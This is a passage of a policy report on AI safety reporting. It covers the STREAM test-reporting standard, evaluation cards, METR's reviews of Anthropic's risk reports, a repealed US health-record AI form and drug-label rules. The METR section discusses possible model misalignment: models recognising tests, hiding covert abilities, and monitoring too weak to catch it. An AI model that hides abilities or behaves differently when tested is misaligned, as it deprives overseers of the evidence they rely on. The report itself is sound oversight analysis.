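This would address the main weakness of SB 53, which is that a company writes the promises it later interprets. The report also addresses the independence of auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. One proposed remedy is for state officials, rather than companies, to choose the auditors. Other recommendations include cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

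It is less clear whether small models would benefit. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes baseline standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. The second description is closer to California's legislation so far. The recommendations aren't binding, and legislators can start introducing bills to enact them on December 7.

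Congress could supersede the state laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* urges it to turn the common elements of the three laws into a national framework, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". One federal report would be simpler for developers than three state ones, but a weak federal law could stop states from requiring more. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

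The three main proposals now in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they rely on what developers choose to report. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model, so the developer would have to convince an official as well as publish a document. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could check a safety report against the tests behind it.

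## STREAM, a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to summarise their risk assessments, but none of the three laws specifies how to describe a test. Two developers can therefore both report that a model is below their threshold for biological risk after running very different tests. One may have asked 50 multiple-choice questions with the model's safeguards switched on, while the other may have spent weeks trying to get the best possible answers from its model and compared them with those of working scientists. A reader who sees only the two conclusions can't tell which has better support.

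Knowing a test's name isn't always enough to compare scores. OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a published set of questions about laboratory procedures, but changed the questions from multiple choice to open answers to make the test harder and more realistic, so its score isn't comparable with another company's score on the original. The example comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025), which proposed a common standard for reporting such tests.

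### Twenty-eight criteria

STREAM covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge in which a model answers a fixed set of questions or completes a fixed set of tasks. Its eight authors include researchers from METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) and GovAI (an AI policy research group), as well as Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on the California report. The three lead authors separately expanded an earlier checklist by one of the group, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

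The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully meets, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. The table gives one criterion from each group. "Elicitation" means the effort to get a model to perform at its best.

| Group | Criteria | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Say whether a score is strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability | Give the scores that would show this, and say whether the developer chose them before the test |
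| Test construction and grading | 9 | State the number of questions | If the developer used only part of a test, give its full length and explain the selection |
| Elicitation | 3 | Identify the version tested and its safeguards | If it wasn't the released version, estimate the difference in ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Give a margin of error | Add the number of times the developer ran the test |
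| Baseline | 5 | State how many people took the test for comparison, and their qualifications | Explain how the developer recruited them |
| Interpretation | 5 | Say what evidence would have changed the conclusion | Say whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider |

Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, so a single test doesn't normally have to meet them all. A test with open answers, human graders and a human comparison has to meet 23. The five criteria on interpretation can apply once to a whole report.

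Several criteria address misleading scores. Testing a model only with its safeguards on may make it look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. But switching them off can also lower a score. On two tests, one earlier OpenAI model did better with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also damaged its abilities. STREAM therefore requires developers to say which safeguards were on, and recommends testing with and without them. If another AI model marks the answers, the developer has to name it, since AI graders sometimes favour models from their own family.

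The interpretation group requires developers to say how long their safety team had to consider the results before release, because some teams have had only days or hours. Developers must also predict how much better the model could become at the task over the next three to six months, as people find new ways to use it.

Only information in the report itself counts. If a test's designers published a human comparison in their own paper, the developer still has to include it in the report. This makes reports longer, but it saves readers from searching several documents for one number, as readers of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 update had to do to learn about the model's safeguards.

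### One result rewritten

Suppose a system card contains this line: "The model scored 58% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, below our human experts, so it does not reach our risk threshold." All numbers in this example are invented. A version closer to the standard might read as follows.

> We gave the model all 200 short-answer questions in the test, which ask why a routine laboratory experiment has failed. Before we started, we told a government testing institute that a score of 62% or more would put the model over our risk threshold. We tested the version we later released, with its filters off, and it refused no questions. It could search the web, and in a single run it scored 58% (95% confidence interval 51% to 65%). Two biologists graded each answer without knowing whether a person or the model had written it, and they mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).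 Twelve biologists with doctorates, whom we recruited through a professional society and paid, took the same test with web access and averaged 64% (95% confidence interval 55% to 73%).

The score hasn't changed, but the conclusion now looks much weaker. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, the model's confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

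which comes to 58% plus or minus 7 points. The developer's own threshold of 62% lies inside that range, so the test has not shown that the model is below it. The gap of six points between the model and the experts could easily be chance too. With 1,000 questions the same score would have had an interval of 55% to 61%, and the original sentence would have been right about the threshold.

For full marks, the developer would also have to include a sample question, explain who wrote the marking scheme and describe its prompts, among other things. It could black out most of the question if the content was sensitive.

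McCaslin and colleagues tried their scoring system on several published safety reports. They also had five people score the same two reports with a near-final draft, to see whether different readers would reach similar results. The purpose was to find unclear wording, not to rank developers. But the criteria are specific enough to apply to complaints about recent model cards. If Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint about the biology decision on Mythos 5.2 is right, that model's card would get no points on the criterion about evidence that would change the conclusion.

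### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two later projects with similar names try to standardise reporting for AI tests in general, including tests of ordinary abilities such as mathematics.

| | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Each chemical or biological test in a safety report | The published tests of one model | Published results for thousands of models |
| Format | Checklist and three-page template | One-page summary | Searchable website |
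| Completed by | The developer | The developer | Software, from public sources |
| Verdict | Up to one point per criterion | None | Warnings about gaps and conflicts, but no grades |

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (*EvalCards*, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on the reporting of AI tests and designed a short card to fix the problems they found. The card lists the languages and input types the developer tested, the results for abilities and safety, and any outside risk assessment. They also want each developer to name a team to answer challenges to its claims and to publish deadlines for replies, neither of which has an equivalent in STREAM.

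The completed cards show how little safety information can accompany a small model. The card for OLMo-2 7B, an open model, has nine results for ability and one for safety, and doesn't explain how the safety score was calculated. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller model from Alibaba, has eleven results for ability and lists 63 languages, but its safety section is empty. Neither card includes an outside risk assessment. These are only two models, and an empty box doesn't prove that the developer did no testing, but a buyer couldn't use these cards to compare the models' safety.

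Developers have rarely adopted documentation that they must fill in by hand, so *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead presents software that collects results that are already public and puts them in one format. By June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 tests and about 102,000 results. For a score such as "99% on MATH", the software identifies the test version, subset of questions and scoring rule that produced it. Readers can choose a technical or plain-language view.

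Results for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both published results for the same model and test, outsiders had recorded an average of 16.6% of these settings and developers had recorded none. These omissions matter because a second party rarely checks the score. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had published results. In 94 of the 181 sets of results from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

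Another of the project's headline figures is less reliable. The median test had only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for, but their system matched just 211 of the 635 tests to a record describing how the test worked. The median test therefore very likely has no matched record, so the figure partly measures how much the software found. The missing settings are stronger evidence, since the developers who published the scores must have known those settings.

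### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A developer could follow STREAM perfectly and still run a bad test, because the standard covers only how well the test is described. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. Someone still has to decide whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. METR has done this repeatedly for Anthropic, which publishes risk reports covering its models together, as well as system cards for individual releases.

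Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case on misalignment into numbered claims. For example, it argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all their behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low" and listed ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

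In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the 186-page public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

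Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, since they relied entirely on Anthropic's report and did not examine the models or the company's records. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and METR says it made only minor changes after the company's comments and kept all its conclusions.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on a different subject, the part of Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people inside the company used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on this evidence alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, led it to agree that the risk was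 very low. A reporting standard for surveys could have exposed the miscount, but it would not have fixed the small sample.

The November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), used much more non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. The disagreement matters because such a threshold is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low.

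Anthropic accepts much of the general argument for better evidence. In November it published advice on safety testing, writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it". Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that the company wants developers to check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document how they set up each test. All three are STREAM criteria. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also defended the company's record in a reply reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, citing its long model cards and reports as costly efforts to inform the public about AI's risks. The effort is real, but most of METR's objections concern what the evidence can prove, and longer reports don't necessarily make the evidence stronger.

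### Secrecy, ageing tests and paperwork

Some details of these tests could help an attacker. STREAM lets developers omit them from the public report without losing points if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body confirms what it has seen. Anthropic has tried something similar with METR. It shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its 2025 pilot report on sabotage by AI models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) also received non-public evidence for its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

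The arrangement depends on the outside reviewer being free to report bad news. Anthropic's veto over the October review was a serious weakness, even though the company didn't use it. The November review's terms were better. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

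Tests also go out of date. ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic had become less sure of its "low" rating for automated research because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Readers would learn very little from even a perfect description of such a test. McCaslin and colleagues call their standard "version 1" and expect to revise it, which would keep the standard current but not the tests. The requirement to say whether a score is strong evidence is more useful here, because a developer has to admit when a high score is no longer conclusive.

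STREAM's designers tried to keep their checklist from becoming a box-filling exercise by replacing vague questions with specific ones. A developer can answer "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with almost any sentence, but a question about the question-writers' experience in the field is harder to bluff through. This should make empty answers easier to spot, though a company could still choose a test that makes its model look good and describe it impeccably. It could also report its tests well and miss a problem elsewhere. Anthropic's August report disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and no description of a biology test would have revealed that gap.

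The paperwork seems manageable. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. Running the tests costs far more, especially paying experts to take them for comparison. STREAM lets developers compare a model that isn't at the frontier with a higher-scoring frontier model instead of with people. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it skipped its hardest biology tests on GPT-6 Luna because an older model had scored higher on the easier ones.

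That would make it much easier to extend the standard to small models, but the comparison is reassuring only to the extent that the larger model is safe. As flagships improve, small models can become steadily more dangerous and still score below the latest flagship. McCaslin and colleagues call this a "ratcheting" effect. A developer that uses the allowance therefore also needs a fixed reference point, such as a score that experts agree would be worrying in any model.

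## The federal rule on AI in American health records

No law requires developers to follow STREAM. In health care, though, the US government prescribed a detailed form for AI tools, which software companies have had to use since January 2025. The government has already repealed it, effective December 28, 2026.

### Who had to fill in the form

The form came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but doctors and hospitals need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects their payments, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. By early 2024, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS,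 ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). For the companies that make this software, a condition of certification therefore works much like a law.

ONC published the rule, known as HTI-1, in January 2024. It covered tools that learn patterns from training data and produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform* lists alerts, dashboards and patient lists among the tools that could qualify. The definition had no threshold for size or computing power, so it included simple statistical models as well as large language models. Within one industry, HTI-1 came closer to uniform coverage than California's SB 53 does.

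ONC called the required information "source attributes", and many people compared it to a nutrition label. Whether a company had to supply it depended on how the tool reached the hospital. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a company had to provide the information for any predictive tool it supplied as part of its certified software, even if another company had developed the tool.

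| How the hospital got the tool | Who had to supply the information |
|---|---|
| The record software's developer built it and included it | That developer |
| Another company built it, and the record software's developer included it | Still the record software's developer |
| The hospital built it or bought it separately | Nobody, but the record software had to let the hospital or the tool's maker enter the information |

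The gap in the last row was large. If two hospitals used the same tool, but one got it as part of its record software and the other got it directly from its maker, only the first could count on getting a completed form.

Doctors and nurses could see the information in the software they already used. It had to be in plain language, either on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The form was for users of the software, so patients did not get the same access.

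### The 31 attributes

HTI-1 required 31 pieces of information, in nine groups, about each predictive tool. The table shows some of them for an invented tool that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Real entries would be longer.

| Group | Attributes | Example for the sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Gives the risk of sepsis in the next six hours, from 0 to 100; the developer paid for the work |
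| Purpose | 4 | Prompts nurses on adult wards to check a patient; does not choose treatment |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Unsuitable for children; unreliable in the first two hours after admission |
| Development data | 4 | 240,000 admissions to four city hospitals; uses age but not race |
| Fairness | 2 | The developer compared missed cases by sex, race and age |
| External validation | 4 | A university tested the tool on 30,000 admissions to a rural hospital |
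| Measured performance | 5 | Caught 80% of cases in the city hospitals and 60% in the rural one; no studies of its effect on deaths |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | The developer checks accuracy every three months; no results yet from this hospital |
| Updates | 2 | A new version every year; corrections within 30 days of finding a fault |

A rural hospital could learn a lot from the performance entry. Suppose that 50 of its next 1,000 patients develop sepsis and the tool raises an alarm for 150. If it catches 60% of the cases, as in the university's test, then

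- it finds 30 patients with sepsis and misses 20,
- 120 of its 150 alarms are false, and
- an alarm is right 30 ÷ 150 = 20% of the time.

At the city hospitals' rate, the tool would have missed only 10. The rural hospital might still want it, but would be foolish to let nurses assume a patient is safe because no alarm has sounded.

The form covered much the same subjects as the 2018 model card, with more on outside testing and on what happens after installation. Unlike the EU's Model Documentation Form, it had fields for test results. But HTI-1 specified the subjects to cover and not how to measure them, so two developers' results might not be comparable. For some items, including external validation, the software could show that no information was available. That is still useful, because a hospital can ask why nobody has tested a tool outside the place where its developer built it.

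Developers also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied and keep the information up to date. They had about a year to prepare. Fox reports in *ONC inks final health IT certification rule* that ONC postponed some of the rule's deadlines, but not those for decision support.

HTI-1 shows that a regulator can write one form for all of an industry's AI tools, however different, and build it into software that nearly every hospital already has. It is much weaker evidence that developers will fill in such a form well, because a completed field can still give the reader very little information.

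### The repeal

In December 2024, just before the requirement took effect, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, under a new administration, the office proposed abolishing the source attributes.

The proposal, HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on December 29, 2025, less than a year after the requirement began to apply. It would remove 34 of ONC's 60 certification criteria and revise seven more, including the one on decision support. ONC would "fully remove" what it called the AI model card requirements from that criterion, according to its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* explains that ONC proposed this change because nobody had demonstrated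 that the information was useful in clinical practice and because the White House wanted less regulation of AI.

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association supported much of it but asked ONC to keep the decision support criterion unchanged. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay, says that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the AI form. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to vet AI tools themselves without standard information. Software developers, however, told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the information. The EHR Association (2026), which represents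 makers of health record software, welcomed the final rule in general terms without mentioning the AI form.

ONC published that final rule on October 28, 2026. It dropped 20 of the 34 removals but still abolished the AI form. Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the form while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

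The criteria that ONC kept suggest that the AI form might have survived if people had needed it for a specific task. ONC kept a requirement to list patients' implanted devices because a Medicare quality measure depended on it, according to National Law Review. It also delayed the end of an older format for exchanging records after rural and safety-net providers, among others, said their work still relied on it. Defenders of the AI form said that transparency was valuable, and ONC agreed but removed the form anyway.

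The expected savings don't tell us much about what the form cost. The health department puts them at $1.55 billion, which Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, breaks down as $108.1 million a year for ever, discounted at 7%. The value today of a permanent annual saving is

annual saving ÷ discount rate = $108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion

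which matches the official figure apart from a small difference, probably due to rounding or timing. That total covers every change in HTI-5, including many that have nothing to do with AI. Hospitals shouldn't expect lower prices either. ONC assumed that developers would spend the savings on new technology, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

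### Did anybody read it?

There is little published evidence on the form's use, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. Developers say that few clinicians looked at the form. They may well be right, since they can see how customers use their software, but they also had a stake because they bore the cost of providing the form.

The form's defenders mostly accept that clinicians didn't read it. Nonalgorithmic agrees with ONC that few read it at the bedside, but argues that its real readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and safety-check AI tools. This is plausible, because a committee deciding whether to install a tool across a hospital has more time to study training data than a nurse with a sick patient. But this only suggests who should find the form useful. We would still need to know how often these committees asked for it and what they did differently as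 a result.

Counting the form's readers could easily understate its effect. A hospital might have 3,000 clinicians who never open the form for a sepsis tool, while five members of its AI committee read it once, notice the poor result at the rural hospital and decide not to install the tool. Fewer than 0.2% of the staff would have read the form, yet it would have affected the care of every patient on the wards. A better study would compare hospitals' purchases with and without the form, or at least ask committees which tools they had rejected or restricted because of it. ONC proposed the repeal too soon for anyone to have done much of this research.

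A regulator who wants a standard form to last should therefore collect evidence about its readers from the start. HTI-1's supporters needed examples of hospitals that had avoided a bad tool because of the form. Without such examples, it was hard to answer critics who said nobody read the form, even though those critics were probably counting the wrong people.

Even a widely read form would leave out much of what matters after installation. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human clinical review. If the reviewers left the AI's approvals alone, they reversed

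(84 − 62) ÷ (100 − 62) ≈ 58%

of the decisions in which it had not approved a request. This was a tool for an insurance programme and not part of a hospital's record software, so HTI-1 probably didn't cover it. But no document written before launch could have contained that number. HTI-1 had fields for local results, which somebody still had to measure.

### What hospitals are left with

The form remains a legal requirement until HTI-5 takes effect. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule, lists the effective date as December 28. After that, hospitals will be entitled to less information than they were before HTI-1. The older certification rules required a few facts about decision support, such as its developer, its funding source and the research behind it. HTI-1 moved those items into its own list, and HTI-5 removes the whole list, including the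 part for tools based on published medical evidence rather than patterns in data. The older criterion expired in January 2025, and ONC declined to restore it.

ONC is right that other rules still apply, but they don't cover the same things. According to Nonalgorithmic, many of the tools inside health record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. That leaves only the rule against discrimination, and a tool that misses 40% of sepsis cases in every group of patients might not breach it.

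Hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so at every purchase and model update. A large hospital chain can probably insist on this. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer people to check the answers. Yet it may need the external test results more, because its patients are less likely to resemble the training data. Developers may also have to answer slightly different questions for each customer, which would add back some of the work that the repeal should save them.

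The repeal shows how quickly a regulator can remove an AI disclosure requirement it created. ONC had created the form by regulation, so it could abolish it without a vote in Congress, and the repeal's effective date is only 364 days after the proposal. By contrast, California's legislature would have to pass a new law to repeal SB 53. But a regulator can also improve a form just as quickly. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, and Legal 500 reports that the health department could propose that rule before the end of 2026.

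## How drug labels are standardised

The federal form for AI in health records lasted less than two years, but RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, says American drug labels have had a standard format since 1979. These labels are probably the most thoroughly tested compulsory safety documents with a uniform layout. "Label" here means the long document for doctors, also called the package insert, not the sticker on the bottle.

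### Half a page, then 17 sections

By 2000, drug labels had become so long and complex that doctors struggled to find the most important information, which is the same problem readers have with system cards today. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) surveyed doctors, ran focus groups and developed several prototypes. The resulting rule, the FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006), kept the long document but added a summary at the front.

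The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires this summary, called Highlights, to fit on half a page in two columns of small type. A boxed warning, the most prominent kind, can add up to 20 lines. References to the full text include the section number. Highlights also lists recent major changes, with dates, for at least a year, and a line in the margin of the full text marks the new wording. By comparison, the summary of Anthropic's September system card is four pages long.

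A drug label begins with Highlights and a table of contents, followed by 17 numbered sections. eCFR's *Requirements on content and format of labeling* sets out the order of these sections. Warnings are always in section 5 and clinical studies in section 14, so a doctor who knows one label can find the same information in another.

Companies can leave out sections that clearly don't apply, but they often have to disclose what they don't know. For instance, if nobody has shown that a drug is safe and effective in children, the company normally has to state this on the label. A similar rule for AI would have required a sentence in the empty safety section of the EvalCard for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base.

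The 2006 format applies only to drugs approved, or approved for a new use, since mid-2001. Older drugs keep an older layout because FDA reasoned that doctors are more likely to look up recent drugs. Applying the same reasoning to AI would be risky, since Haiku 4.5 is far easier to hijack with hidden instructions than its successor.

### Four levels of warning

The rule sorts risks by how serious they are and how good the evidence is.

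| Part of the label | Risks that belong there | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | The gravest, especially those that may cause death or serious injury | Normally data from patients; serious harm to animals can be enough if there are none |
| Contraindications | Situations where the danger clearly outweighs any possible benefit | A known hazard, not a theoretical one |
| Warnings and precautions | Other harms that matter to treatment | Reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm, without proof |
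| Adverse reactions | Unwanted effects in general | Some basis for believing that the drug causes them |

The rule in the third row matters most for keeping labels current. A company must add a warning about a significant hazard as soon as reasonable evidence links the hazard to its drug, even if no one has proved that the drug is the cause.

Labels must also give the rate of each common side effect in the trials alongside the rate for a comparator, such as a placebo, unless the comparison is unavailable or misleading. If 10% of patients on a drug get headaches and 9% of patients on a placebo do too, the drug probably accounts for only one of the ten percentage points. A reader who saw only the 10% figure could not tell this.

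### The label for Abilify

Abilify's label shows what this format does well and what it can miss. FDA approved the drug for schizophrenia and several other conditions, and also as an extra treatment for people whose depression persists on an antidepressant. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) examined the label then in use.

The boxed warning near the top covers two dangers: a higher death rate among elderly people with dementia-related psychosis, and suicidal thoughts in young people taking antidepressants. Both warnings apply to whole classes of drugs. Further down, Highlights must name Abilify's own class, the atypical antipsychotics, alongside its approved uses. Section 1 gives the approved uses, section 2 the doses and section 4 the patients who must not take it, namely those allergic to it. Section 5 describes dangers such as neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a rare and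 sometimes fatal reaction with high fever and rigid muscles.

Section 6 covers side effects. In the depression trials, 25% of patients on Abilify had akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, compared with 4% on a placebo.

Section 14 of a drug label should explain how well the drug works. For depression, that section of Abilify's label said only that the drug "was superior to placebo in reducing mean MADRS total scores" (MADRS is a 60-point depression scale). Schwartz and Woloshin found the missing figures in FDA's review of the drug. On average, patients on Abilify improved by 3 points more than patients on a placebo. Out of every 100 patients, about 11 more had a clinically important improvement, and 21 more had akathisia. A doctor with only the label could not have weighed the benefit against the risk of akathisia.

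The omission broke no rule. FDA's guidance suggested giving less detail when a trial measured something that doesn't translate easily into everyday practice. It gave depression scales as an example. Schwartz and Woloshin thought this advice made the problem worse, and that FDA should instead explain what the numbers mean.

Patients got even less information. FDA requires a separate leaflet, the Medication Guide, for drugs it considers to have serious side effects. Abilify's guide listed akathisia among milder complaints such as headache and nausea, with no indication of how common any of them was or how much the drug might help. In *Medication Guides*, FDA has since proposed a standard one-page leaflet for all prescription drugs taken outside hospital.

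### From the trial to the label

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until FDA has approved it. The company writes the proposed label and submits it as part of its application. FDA's reviewers can spend up to a year on the evidence, and FDA also reviews and approves the label's text.

The evidence behind drug labels varies. Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026) report in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* that over 80% of approvals in 1995–1997 were based on at least two main trials, compared with only about half in 2015–2017. Companies must show that a drug works better than a control, but they don't have to show that it works much better, or compare it with existing treatments.

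Although the FDA has the power to block a drug, it can approve a label that leaves out much of what its reviewers know. Wang and colleagues found that labels for new cancer drugs reported fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers had considered important to the decision. Schwartz and Woloshin describe the label for Zometa, a drug for dangerously high calcium in cancer patients, which warned that an unapproved double dose could damage the kidneys. It didn't mention that 33% of patients on that dose had died in the trials, compared with 19% on the approved dose.

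Trials also miss some side effects, especially in kinds of patients they didn't include. Highlights must therefore give phone numbers for reporting suspected reactions to the company and to FDA. Section 6 lists reactions from these reports separately from those seen in trials. This is sensible because the reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. Reports of AI incidents likewise don't show how often people used a model without trouble.

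Since 2007, FDA has also been able to order a company to change its label when new safety information emerges. It can set deadlines and enforce them instead of relying on voluntary updates, as DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* explains. In 2018 Congress extended this power to some cases where a drug works less well than expected. FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025) is a draft of new instructions to companies on the process. RAPS reports that the drug industry's trade association has asked FDA to state that it cannot use the power to narrow a drug's approved uses.

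### Who answers for an outdated warning

Two Supreme Court cases gave different answers for original drugs and generic copies. In the first, a clinic injected Diana Levine with the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method called IV push, and she lost part of her arm. She sued the manufacturer, Wyeth, arguing that its label should have warned more strongly against the method. Wyeth replied that FDA had approved the label. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, FDA had made a similar argument in the introduction to the 2006 rule, saying that approved labels override conflicting state law.

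Levine won by six votes to three in March 2009, SCOTUSblog's *Wyeth v. Levine* records. The official summary of the decision, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine*, states that the manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times". FDA's rules allow a company to strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, and Wyeth had not done so. (Highlights is different. Except for minor changes, a company needs FDA's approval before altering it, so the half page that doctors are most likely to read can be the last part to change.)

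Makers of generic drugs don't have the same freedom, because a generic must carry the same label as the original. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), two women had developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic stomach drug. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could not sue the manufacturers under state law for failing to warn them, because federal law did not let those companies strengthen the label on their own. A patient's right to compensation could therefore depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name drug or the generic.

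FDA proposed a rule that would have let generic drug companies update their own warnings, but abandoned it (Pink Sheet, *Generic Labeling Rule Dies In Latest Reg Agenda*). FDA can still order changes to generic labels, so it can get an outdated warning corrected if it notices the problem.

A similar gap could easily arise in AI. Suppose a law made downstream providers pass on a developer's risk disclosure word for word. Only the developer could correct the disclosure, but users of a medical chatbot would complain to the company running it, and the developer might never hear those complaints. To avoid this, the law would have to let the downstream provider add its own warnings and require it to report problems to the developer.

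### The drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, both doctors at Dartmouth, designed a one-page alternative for ordinary readers. Their drug facts box is a table comparing benefits and side effects between people in a trial who took the drug and those who didn't.

One reason to give both rates is that a relative figure can mislead. An advertisement for the cholesterol drug Lipitor claimed that it cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half". The risk over four years had fallen from 2.8% to 1.5%, so

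- the relative reduction was (2.8 − 1.5) ÷ 2.8 ≈ 46%, and
- the absolute reduction was 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3 percentage points.

Both figures are correct, but a patient can learn how much they stand to gain only from the second. AI companies use relative figures too. Google announced that Gemini 4 Carbon makes about half as many unsupported claims as Argon. That would be a drop of about 10 percentage points if Argon's rate were 20%, but only about 0.1 points if it were 0.2%.

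Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague Gilbert Welch tested the box in two randomised trials, published in 2009. In the first, 231 adults saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs. The names, Maxtor and Amcid, were invented, but the data were real, and Maxtor was clearly better. For 109 people, the advertisements had drug facts boxes, while the other 122 got the usual small-print summary of risks and side effects, according to Wiencke in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*.

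| Result | With the box | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that Maxtor was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Second trial: knew how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack | 72% | 9% |

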